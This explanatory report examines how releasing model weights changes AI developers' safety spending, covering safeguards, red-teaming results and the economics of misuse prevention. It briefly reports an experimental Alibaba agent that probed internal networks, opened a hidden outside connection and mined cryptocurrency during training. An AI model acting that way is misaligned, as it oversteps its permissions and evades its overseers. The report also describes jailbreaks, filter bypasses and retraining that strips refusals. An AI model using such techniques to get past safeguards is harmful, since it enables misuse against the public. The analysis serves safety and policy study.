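# Open-weight release and developers' safety spending

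## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and what counts as safety spending?

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To produce a reply, a fairly short program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step, so they come to hold everything the model has learned. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on open models by a European think tank, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and, with some further training, change how it behaves.

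Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to what is called a closed model. The customer sends a request, and the company's computers run the model and return only the answer. Other developers release an open-weight model by posting the file on a public site, usually Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Several large companies do both. The choice may affect how much a developer spends to keep its models from causing harm, and what it spends the money on.

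Companies publish weights for several reasons. CFG mentions a belief in open science, the hope that a free model will raise demand for the company's other products, and the view that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses. Users also benefit. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings.

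### What a release contains

The file can be enormous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on the release, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. No ordinary home computer can hold that in memory. Meta has tuned its smaller Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, to run on two linked top-end Apple desktops. People without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, which then decides, instead of the developer, which filters to put around it.

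Open-weight models are usually not open source, though many people call them that. A fully open-source model would come with its training data and training code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most frontier releases leave both out. The framework, written by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer publishes and under which licence. The missing data matters for safety because outsiders can test what a model knows but cannot inspect the data to check a developer's claim that it removed dangerous material before training.

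Licences vary too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, lets anyone host and resell its models, whereas Meta requires any business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before selling access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot and the French company Mistral restrict commercial hosting in similar ways. These clauses protect the developer's income but do very little to stop someone who intends to misuse the model and ignore the licence.

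Customers can sometimes retrain closed models too, so the distinction between open and closed models is not completely sharp. Google lets customers retrain several Gemini models, but the training happens on Google's platform with its safety measures still in place, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a US nonprofit. People who download a model's weights don't have to keep its safety measures in place.

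### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, because other people then have copies and can make more. Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" for this reason.

The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro in April 2026 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive there is. Five months later, DeepSeek (2026) announced that a newer and cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, had overtaken V4-Pro, and that from 14 September its service would answer every V4-Pro request with V4.1-Flash instead. This moved all of DeepSeek's paying customers to the new model at once, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro can still use it.

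DeepSeek retired the model for reasons of cost and performance. If the model had instead had a dangerous flaw, the company could have fixed it for its own customers that afternoon, but everyone else would have had to hear about the fix and choose to install it. Mistakes made before release therefore have more serious consequences when the weights are public. The developer also can't see how people use their own copies of the model.

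### Who releases what

The Future of Life Institute's index, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, records whether each of nine companies protects the weights of its most capable model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral did not. The other six kept their best model closed, but Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had published the weights of older or weaker ones. For xAI, the index lists only the old Grok 1. Only Anthropic had published none. The index did not cover Moonshot.

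Meta's position has shifted most since then. In June its flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. (A separate privacy table in the same index lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting, which contradicts this and looks like an error.) Meta then released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, and a later, open-weight version of Muse Spark on 15 October, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. By then Meta had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which remain available only through its own services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta is therefore still a mixed developer.

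Mistral still releases the weights of its top model. It offered Mistral Large 4 through its paid service on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, though a specialised cybersecurity variant goes to selected partners, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, selling access in late October and posting the weights in early November. A gap of a few weeks between sale and release now seems to be normal, which makes Z.ai hard to classify for now. In August it promised the weights of GLM-5.3 within two weeks of announcing the model, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. Its next flagship, GLM-5.4, went to paying subscribers on 23 November, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported, but a release of its weights is unconfirmed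 as of December. If Z.ai never releases them, it becomes a mixed developer too.

OpenAI and Anthropic still offer their strongest models only through services, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* noted in October.

| Developer | Weights anyone can download | Kept closed | Type | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, V4-Pro | No stronger model known | Most capable model open | DeepSeek, September 2026 |
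| Z.ai | GLM-5; GLM-5.3 promised in August | GLM-5.4, unless its weights are already out | Most capable model open until November; now uncertain | TechNode, November 2026 |
| Mistral | Large 4, Large 3 | A cybersecurity variant for partners | Most capable general model open | news.at, October 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | No stronger model known | Most capable model open | IT之家, November 2026 |
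| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series | Qwen 3.5 Max | Mixed | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Google | Gemma family, latest Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mixed | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss family | GPT-6 Astra | Mixed | news.at, October 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer, Llama 4 | Muse Wonder | Mixed | Arab48, October 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models | Closed | news.at, October 2026 |

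### Six kinds of safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power a developer uses to prevent a model from causing harm. It falls into six kinds, the first of which begins before the model exists.

Training-data filtering removes dangerous material from the data a model learns from. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81% of the hard security problems in the company's own test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is moderate, and the filtered model still scores far above GLM-5.3, which solves 57.1% of the same problems in Moonshot's comparison table.

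The next item is safety training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open an extra round of this training because outsiders can modify the model and run it on their own. The results of safety training don't show how much the developer spent on it. Mistral, for example, says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but that could have taken a week of work or a year.

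Before launch, staff or outside experts test the model to find out what harm it could do. Meta states that Muse Spark Open passed release criteria drawn from its safety framework, the company's published rules for handling severe risks. Testing protects people only if a bad result can delay or stop the release, so the criteria matter as much as the hours of testing.

Deployment-side safeguards are protections in the service around a model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the company banned the accounts and notified those affected. Anthropic could detect the activity and ban the accounts because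 the attackers' requests passed through its own computers.

Spending on weight security pays for protecting a model's weights, and the code and data behind them, from thieves and insiders. It is meant to prevent incidents like the one at Mistral in 2026, when hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs to guard them only until release, but it still has code, user data and unreleased models worth stealing.

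The sixth kind is research that can also make other models safer. The framework by Tse and colleagues is a modest example. Three of its eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which releases weights, and any competitor can use the framework.

Each kind of safety spending can be measured in money, staff time or computing power. Meta's payments to outsiders who report flaws in its systems are measured in money, and Z.ai's three contributors in staff time. Moonshot's comparison between a restricted and an unrestricted model presumably required computing power to train both. These units are hard to convert into one another, so a company with a tiny safety team and long safety-training runs could rank below a rival on headcount and above it on computing power. Developers disclose almost none of these figures, so most comparisons have to rely on indirect evidence, such as test reports, published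 research and the behaviour of the models.

It is also unclear which spending counts as safety spending. During a routine training run at Alibaba, an experimental agent called ROME began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected this activity, which the research team had not noticed. Alibaba would probably record a firewall as ordinary IT spending, but in this case it served as a safety measure. Conversely, some work that could be counted as safety also has a commercial purpose. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro invents answers in 8.3% of cases on one test, down from 23.4% for its predecessor. Fewer false answers prevent some harm, but they also help sell subscriptions. A broad or narrow definition can change a company's total a great deal, so any comparison has to use the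 same definition for every company.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that developers that release weights spend less on safety. The second is that they spend on different safety work, because release makes some protections pointless and others more valuable.

Safety's share of a developer's total spending, or the safety effort behind models of similar ability, is more informative than the absolute amount spent on safety. Z.ai's annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026, and Mistral raised €3 billion in September. Companies of that size will spend less than a much larger rival on nearly everything, whether or not they release their weights.

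The hypotheses differ in what they predict about safety work that keeps its value after a model is downloaded. Data filtered out before training stays out of a downloaded copy unless someone trains the model on it, and testing before release can still prevent the release of a dangerous model. If the first hypothesis is right, we should expect developers that publish weights to do little safety work of any kind. If the second is right, we should expect them to put unusual effort into filtering, safety training and testing, and less into monitoring and guarding the weights.

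DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Moonshot sell access to their models as well as giving the weights away, so they can monitor customers and ban accounts, as closed developers do. If one of them neglects monitoring on its own service, publishing weights is a poor excuse, and the neglect counts as evidence for the first hypothesis.

Developers with both open-weight and closed models allow a cleaner comparison. Meta prepared Muse Spark Open for download and kept Muse Wonder on its own servers, so a difference in how it treated the two can't come from wealth, nationality or company culture, though it could still come from Muse Wonder being the more capable model. A difference between DeepSeek and Anthropic could come from any of these. Both hypotheses could also be true, since a developer that publishes its weights could spend a smaller share on safety and divide that share differently.

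## Which protections are lost once the weights are downloaded?

Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, and the difference between the two versions shows how much protection can lie outside a model. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.1, while only vetted people and organisations get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attack code in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in one component of an outdated Firefox browser. Fable 5.1 does only about as well on cyberattack tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, because filters around Fable detect such requests and redirect them to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone with enough hardware would have the equivalent of Mythos 5.1.

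### A harmful request on a closed service

Someone who wants Fable 5.1 to write an attack on a hospital's software first needs an account. Anthropic vets customers for Mythos, but it knows much less about ordinary users. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

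The request then goes through a filter, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Its early system filtered requests and answers separately, and attackers exploited the gap, for instance by getting the model to answer in code words that looked innocent on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that judges the answer together with the request and can cut an answer off partway through. Its first stage, called a probe, takes little compute because it uses numbers the model already computes internally while it works. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, a separate model that takes more compute, and the two scores together decided whether to block. Fable 5.1's cyber filters follow the same design.

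The model can also refuse harmful requests on its own. In Anthropic's tests with the filters off, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no added instructions, and to 99.53% with the safety instructions that Anthropic places ahead of every conversation on its consumer site. The instructions reduced harmful responses from about one in 19 requests to about one in 210, but they are stored as text on Anthropic's servers and are not part of the weights.

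If the attack code gets past all this, the company still has a record of the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that Anthropic now prompts the model after each response to rate the conversation for possible harm and priority for human review. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, these ratings pick out 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger filter is also Anthropic's, and the figures don't count misuse that both miss.

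Records can reveal far more than the request the model refused. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from this evidence a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

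After an investigation, the company can ban the accounts and warn others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. These cases show that monitoring finds real misuse, but nobody knows how much it misses. Some cases depend on cooperation between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with helping the company discover a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. A ban covers only one company's service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work.

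Finally, the company can repair a safeguard that fails. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and applied it to every customer when the service returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier filters did. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 did.

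### What these layers cost and achieve

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The often-quoted claim that they block 95% of attacks comes from this result.

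The latest version needs only about 1% more computing power and refuses 0.05% of requests in real traffic. The 95% figure doesn't apply to it, because Anthropic tested it differently. Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, whereas attackers on the previous system found 13 in about 695,000 attempts. That is roughly a quarter of the earlier rate, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single success. Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most harmful questions in a field.

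Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber filters and never got a complete working attack out of Fable alone. In four sessions it did get one by combining Fable's answers to innocuous-looking requests with the work of a second, weaker model. Each company's filters can check only the part of a task that passes through its own service.

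Computing is probably the smaller part of what the safeguards cost. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It did not say how many people that was. The company also has to pay for training data, investigators and people who test the safeguards by attacking them.

Safeguards also limit what customers can do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a reporter who asked it "What is protein?" was switched to a weaker model. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier reduced these switches by about 85%, but professional biologists still couldn't use the model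 for much of their research.

### The same request to a downloaded copy

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines sends nothing to the developer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can release filters with a model, but that anyone who has the model can switch them off with almost no effort. The hospital attacker would face the following.

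| Protection | In a downloaded copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Gone | The user needs no account to run the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Optional | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to install them |
| Safety instructions before the conversation | Optional | Whoever runs the copy writes the instructions |
| The model's own refusals | Present at first, but removable | Further training can undo them |
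| Logging and misuse investigation | Gone | The developer never sees the conversation |
| Account ban | Gone | The developer has no access to withdraw |
| Later patch | Optional | The old copy works until its user replaces it |

The optional layers are still worth having. Mistral, for instance, has released Shieldstral, a small guard model, which screens another model's inputs and outputs. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add Shieldstral, check who its customers are and keep its own logs. The bank then has most of the protections of a closed service, but it runs them itself instead of relying on the developer. These layers protect the bank against its customers, but they offer no protection if whoever runs the model, whether a bank or a criminal, chooses to leave them out.

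The cost of running a probe is unlikely to deter an honest host. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-weight version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of a word, while even a small separate filter model needs about 8 billion. The host would still have to train the probe, which takes suitable data and expertise.

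An attacker with a downloaded copy also gets better answers. On a closed service, attackers often have to disguise both the request and the answer to get past the filters, which makes the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Filters can therefore reduce the harm from an attack even when they fail to stop it. An attacker running a copy without filters needs no disguise, so the model keeps its full capability once its refusals are removed.

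### How further training removes refusals

A model learns to refuse through training, and further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues published an early demonstration in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite it alongside five later studies as evidence that further training can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released, whether or not anyone intends it. Tse and colleagues add that common, harmless datasets can have this effect. A company that trains a model on its own paperwork could therefore weaken the refusals without noticing, so it needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

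Later research shows that other alterations to the weights can work as well as further training, and that they can bring out dangerous abilities, not only the willingness to use them. Some of the experiments used the retraining services that companies offer for closed models, so keeping the weights private doesn't remove the weakness entirely. But a company that offers such a service, as Google does for Gemini, can keep its own safeguards around the retrained model.

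Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can only make them harder to remove. People have already published thousands of derivative models with the refusals deliberately removed.

A model's size offers some protection. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This barrier probably limits who can retrain a model more than who can use the retrained version, since one group can retrain it and post the altered weights for everyone else.

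### When a flaw appears after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of their writing. OpenAI could not have recalled those copies if they had shown the same flaw, just as DeepSeek cannot recall copies of V4-Pro. OpenAI also could not have repaired the models that others had built on gpt-oss-120b, and their makers would have had to fix each one separately.

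The power to withdraw a model has a drawback for users. In June 2026, a government order aimed at foreigners left every Fable 5 customer without the model for almost three weeks. An order like that couldn't have switched off a downloaded model.

### Closed services fail too

Anthropic's test results are better than those of some other closed developers. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Expert testers working outside Anthropic's bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version of its filters, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

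A company can also fail to switch its safeguards on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the lapse lasted 11 months. A closed model with neglected safeguards could therefore be easier to misuse in practice than an open-weight model that a careful company hosts.

An open-weight developer loses these layers only on other people's machines and can keep all of them on its own service. Z.ai may have particular reason to keep them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of tasks involving cyberattacks and biology with possible harmful uses, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. With a model like GLM-5.2, stopping such requests depends almost entirely on the safeguards around the service, and none of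 those comes with the download. Z.ai's bans are also weaker than Anthropic's, because a banned customer can download the same model or rent it from another host.

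## Does releasing weights give a developer reason to spend less on safety?

Releasing weights gives a developer good reason to spend less on filters and monitoring, since neither applies to downloaded copies. It also makes testing before release and building lasting safeguards into the weights more valuable to everyone else. Whether the developer pays for that work depends partly on how much of the harm it would bear itself, which at present is probably very little.

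### A small model of where safety work pays

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose that people try to do harm with an AI model, and count the total harm as 1 if nothing stops them. A share q of it would come through the developer's own service and the rest through downloaded copies. Safeguards trained into the weights prevent a share p. On the service, filters and account bans then block a share d of what is left. On a downloaded copy the filters are gone and the attacker can tamper with the weights, so only a part r of p survives. The harm that remains is:

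Residual harm = q(1 − d)(1 − p) + (1 − q)(1 − rp)

If p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the model's training stops half of the harm on the service and the filters stop four-fifths of the rest, so a tenth gets through. On a downloaded copy, the surviving safeguards stop only a tenth of the harm, so nine-tenths gets through.

| Where misuse happens | Improvement | Harm before | Harm after | Reduction |
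|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the service (q = 1) | Better filters, d from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One-fifth on the service (q = 0.2) | Better filters, d from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| One-fifth on the service (q = 0.2) | Safeguards harder to remove, r from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| One-fifth on the service (q = 0.2) | More refusals, equally easy to remove, p from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

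Better filters halve the harm from a closed developer's model but hardly change it for an open-weight developer whose model people mostly misuse outside the developer's own service. For the open-weight developer, making the safeguards harder to remove reduces harm eight times as much as improving the filters. Training the model to refuse more often reduces harm by only 0.02, the same as for the closed developer. This training would reduce harm more after release only if the extra refusals lasted. With r at 0.4, the reduction would be 0.036.

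The table compares benefits but leaves out costs. If a technical limit means that no amount of money can raise r, it would be sensible for an open-weight developer to spend less on trying to raise it.

The model also holds q fixed, which overstates the filters' benefit, because a user whom the service blocks can download the weights instead. With these numbers, the benefit disappears if stricter filters drive 1.2 of every 100 harmful uses from the service to downloaded copies. An open-weight developer therefore has reason to expect less from its filters than a closed developer does, but a weaker reason to drop them altogether, because many people who misuse a chatbot would not go to the trouble of running their own.

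Some of the saving involves no neglect of safety. Filters use computing power for each request, so a developer whose model runs mostly on other companies' machines spends less on them. Those companies pay for filtering instead, if they do any.

### Testing when a mistake is permanent

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause 100 units of harm. If the weights are public and nobody can undo the release, the expected harm is 2 units. If the developer keeps the weights private and can withdraw the model in time to prevent 90% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.2 units. A test that always finds the flaw before release, and leads the developer to fix it, is therefore worth ten times as much when the weights are public.

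That comparison favors the closed developer because it assumes that the company notices the flaw. If it notices only half the time, its expected loss rises to 1.1, and testing the closed model is worth more than half as much as testing the open one. A company can fail to notice a flaw that it has the power to fix. Anthropic's contractor chats, for example, ran without bioweapon filters for 11 months.

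A developer can get some of the same protection by selling access before it publishes the weights. If it finds half of such flaws during the weeks when the model is only on its own service, and can prevent 90% of the harm from those, the expected loss falls from 2.0 to 1.1. Tse and colleagues describe a plan like this for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tried the model first, wider access through the service followed, and the weights were to come after the safety evaluations. Delay also makes hospitals, researchers and defenders wait for a model that may turn out to be harmless.

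Tests are worth this much only if they cover what a modified copy could do and a bad result can stop the release.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

The sums so far include all the harm, whoever suffers it. A developer setting its budget mainly counts the harm that costs it money, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Suppose that is 5% of the total. A test that spares the world an expected loss of 2.0 is then worth 0.1 to the developer. If the test costs 0.5, running it leaves the world as a whole 1.5 better off and the developer 0.4 worse off. A developer that cares only about profit skips the test. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

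Closed developers have the same problem. In the example, their test prevents a loss of only 0.2, so they would have to bear 50% of the harm to gain as much from testing as the open-weight developer does at 5%. Release therefore weakens a company's own reason to test only if it cuts the company's share of the harm to less than a tenth of what it was.

Releasing weights could well give a developer reason to spend less on safety, because it makes responsibility for misuse less clear. When somebody misuses a closed model, the developer has the user's account and logs, and the public knows whose service it was. An attacker with a downloaded copy may be using a version modified by a stranger and hosted by another company. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) observed that developers and users usually expect closed models to meet product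 standards, but that nobody had settled how developers and users of open models divide responsibility for safety. They asked developers to state which precautions they had taken and which they were leaving to others. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still list as unsettled the question of who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes after release.

Competition can also give a developer reason to spend less on safety. DeepSeek lets anyone host and resell its models, so rival hosts benefit from its safety training without paying for it. Customers who find a model's refusals annoying can switch to a derivative that has none.

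Open-weight developers do have commercial reasons to be careful. Banks and hospitals will hesitate to build on a model with a bad reputation, and all four companies that release their best models also sell access to them. Governments can also threaten a developer's market. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department considered measures that would cut off American access to Chinese models without a licence. But the officials' growing complaint was about distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Better safety testing would not address that complaint, so the threat gives Chinese developers little reason to pay for it.

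### Does a model behind the frontier need less safety work?

Developers of open-weight models can argue that their releases add little danger because stronger models already exist. This argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. In the earlier example, if attackers could cause 80 of the 100 units of harm anyway, the flaw adds only 20, and a perfect test is worth 0.4 instead of 2.0. But 0.4 is still twice what the test was worth to the world when the model was closed and its developer could withdraw it.

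Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, establish how much of that harm already happens, and examine the existing defences. The analyst should then estimate how much open models add to the risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, they found six incomplete. They concluded only that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

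They worked through two threats themselves and reached very different answers. They judged the added risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. The added risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular person and share the adapted version with people who had no technical skill. Lagging behind the best closed model did not reduce this risk, since open models were already good enough to cause the harm.

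The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024 and was based on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much less reliable now.

#### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the strongest open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The estimate rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the leading model's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

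The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by a group including the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the lag is closer to eight months than four. The analysis also warns that some hosting companies run open-weight models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

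Averages across many subjects are a poor guide to a specific danger, so the cyber results deserve more weight here. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the open-weight models' lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few.

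CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall. The lag may be wider for newer models. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell far short of the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had already cautioned that its July figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

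#### Behind whom?

An open-weight release can add significant risk even if the model is four months behind closed ones. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made this point in The Next Web: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Filters and account bans keep attackers from freely using Anthropic's best model, so the relevant comparison is with the best model they can use without those obstacles, usually the best open-weight model so far. Kimi K3 was well behind the US leaders, but it did better than GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing. It therefore gave attackers more capability than they had before.

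The marginal-risk argument is much stronger for a model that trails other *open-weight* models. If a model that is at least as capable and no better protected is already on Hugging Face, safety work on the new one prevents very little harm. Developers of trailing models can therefore use the argument to justify a smaller effort, but the developer of the strongest open-weight model can't. An open release also adds less risk where closed models are easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be, because attackers can already misuse those models.

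A cheaper model can add risk even if it is no more capable. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, security tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag is useful as a warning period. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks that is overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. A few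 months is a short time to replace hospital software, so his objection seems right for the organisations most at risk.

Tse and colleagues take a position in between. They recommend the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them, but they give no cut-off in months. They also argue that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, and they warn that small increases add up. If each of five releases adds 4 units of harm to the one before, the total rises by 20, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

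### Laws that treat open release differently

Legal duties could make up for weak commercial incentives, but the European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from part of them. Providers of general-purpose models with public weights and a free and open-source licence don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence that makes large companies sign a separate agreement, as Meta's does for Muse Spark Open, probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

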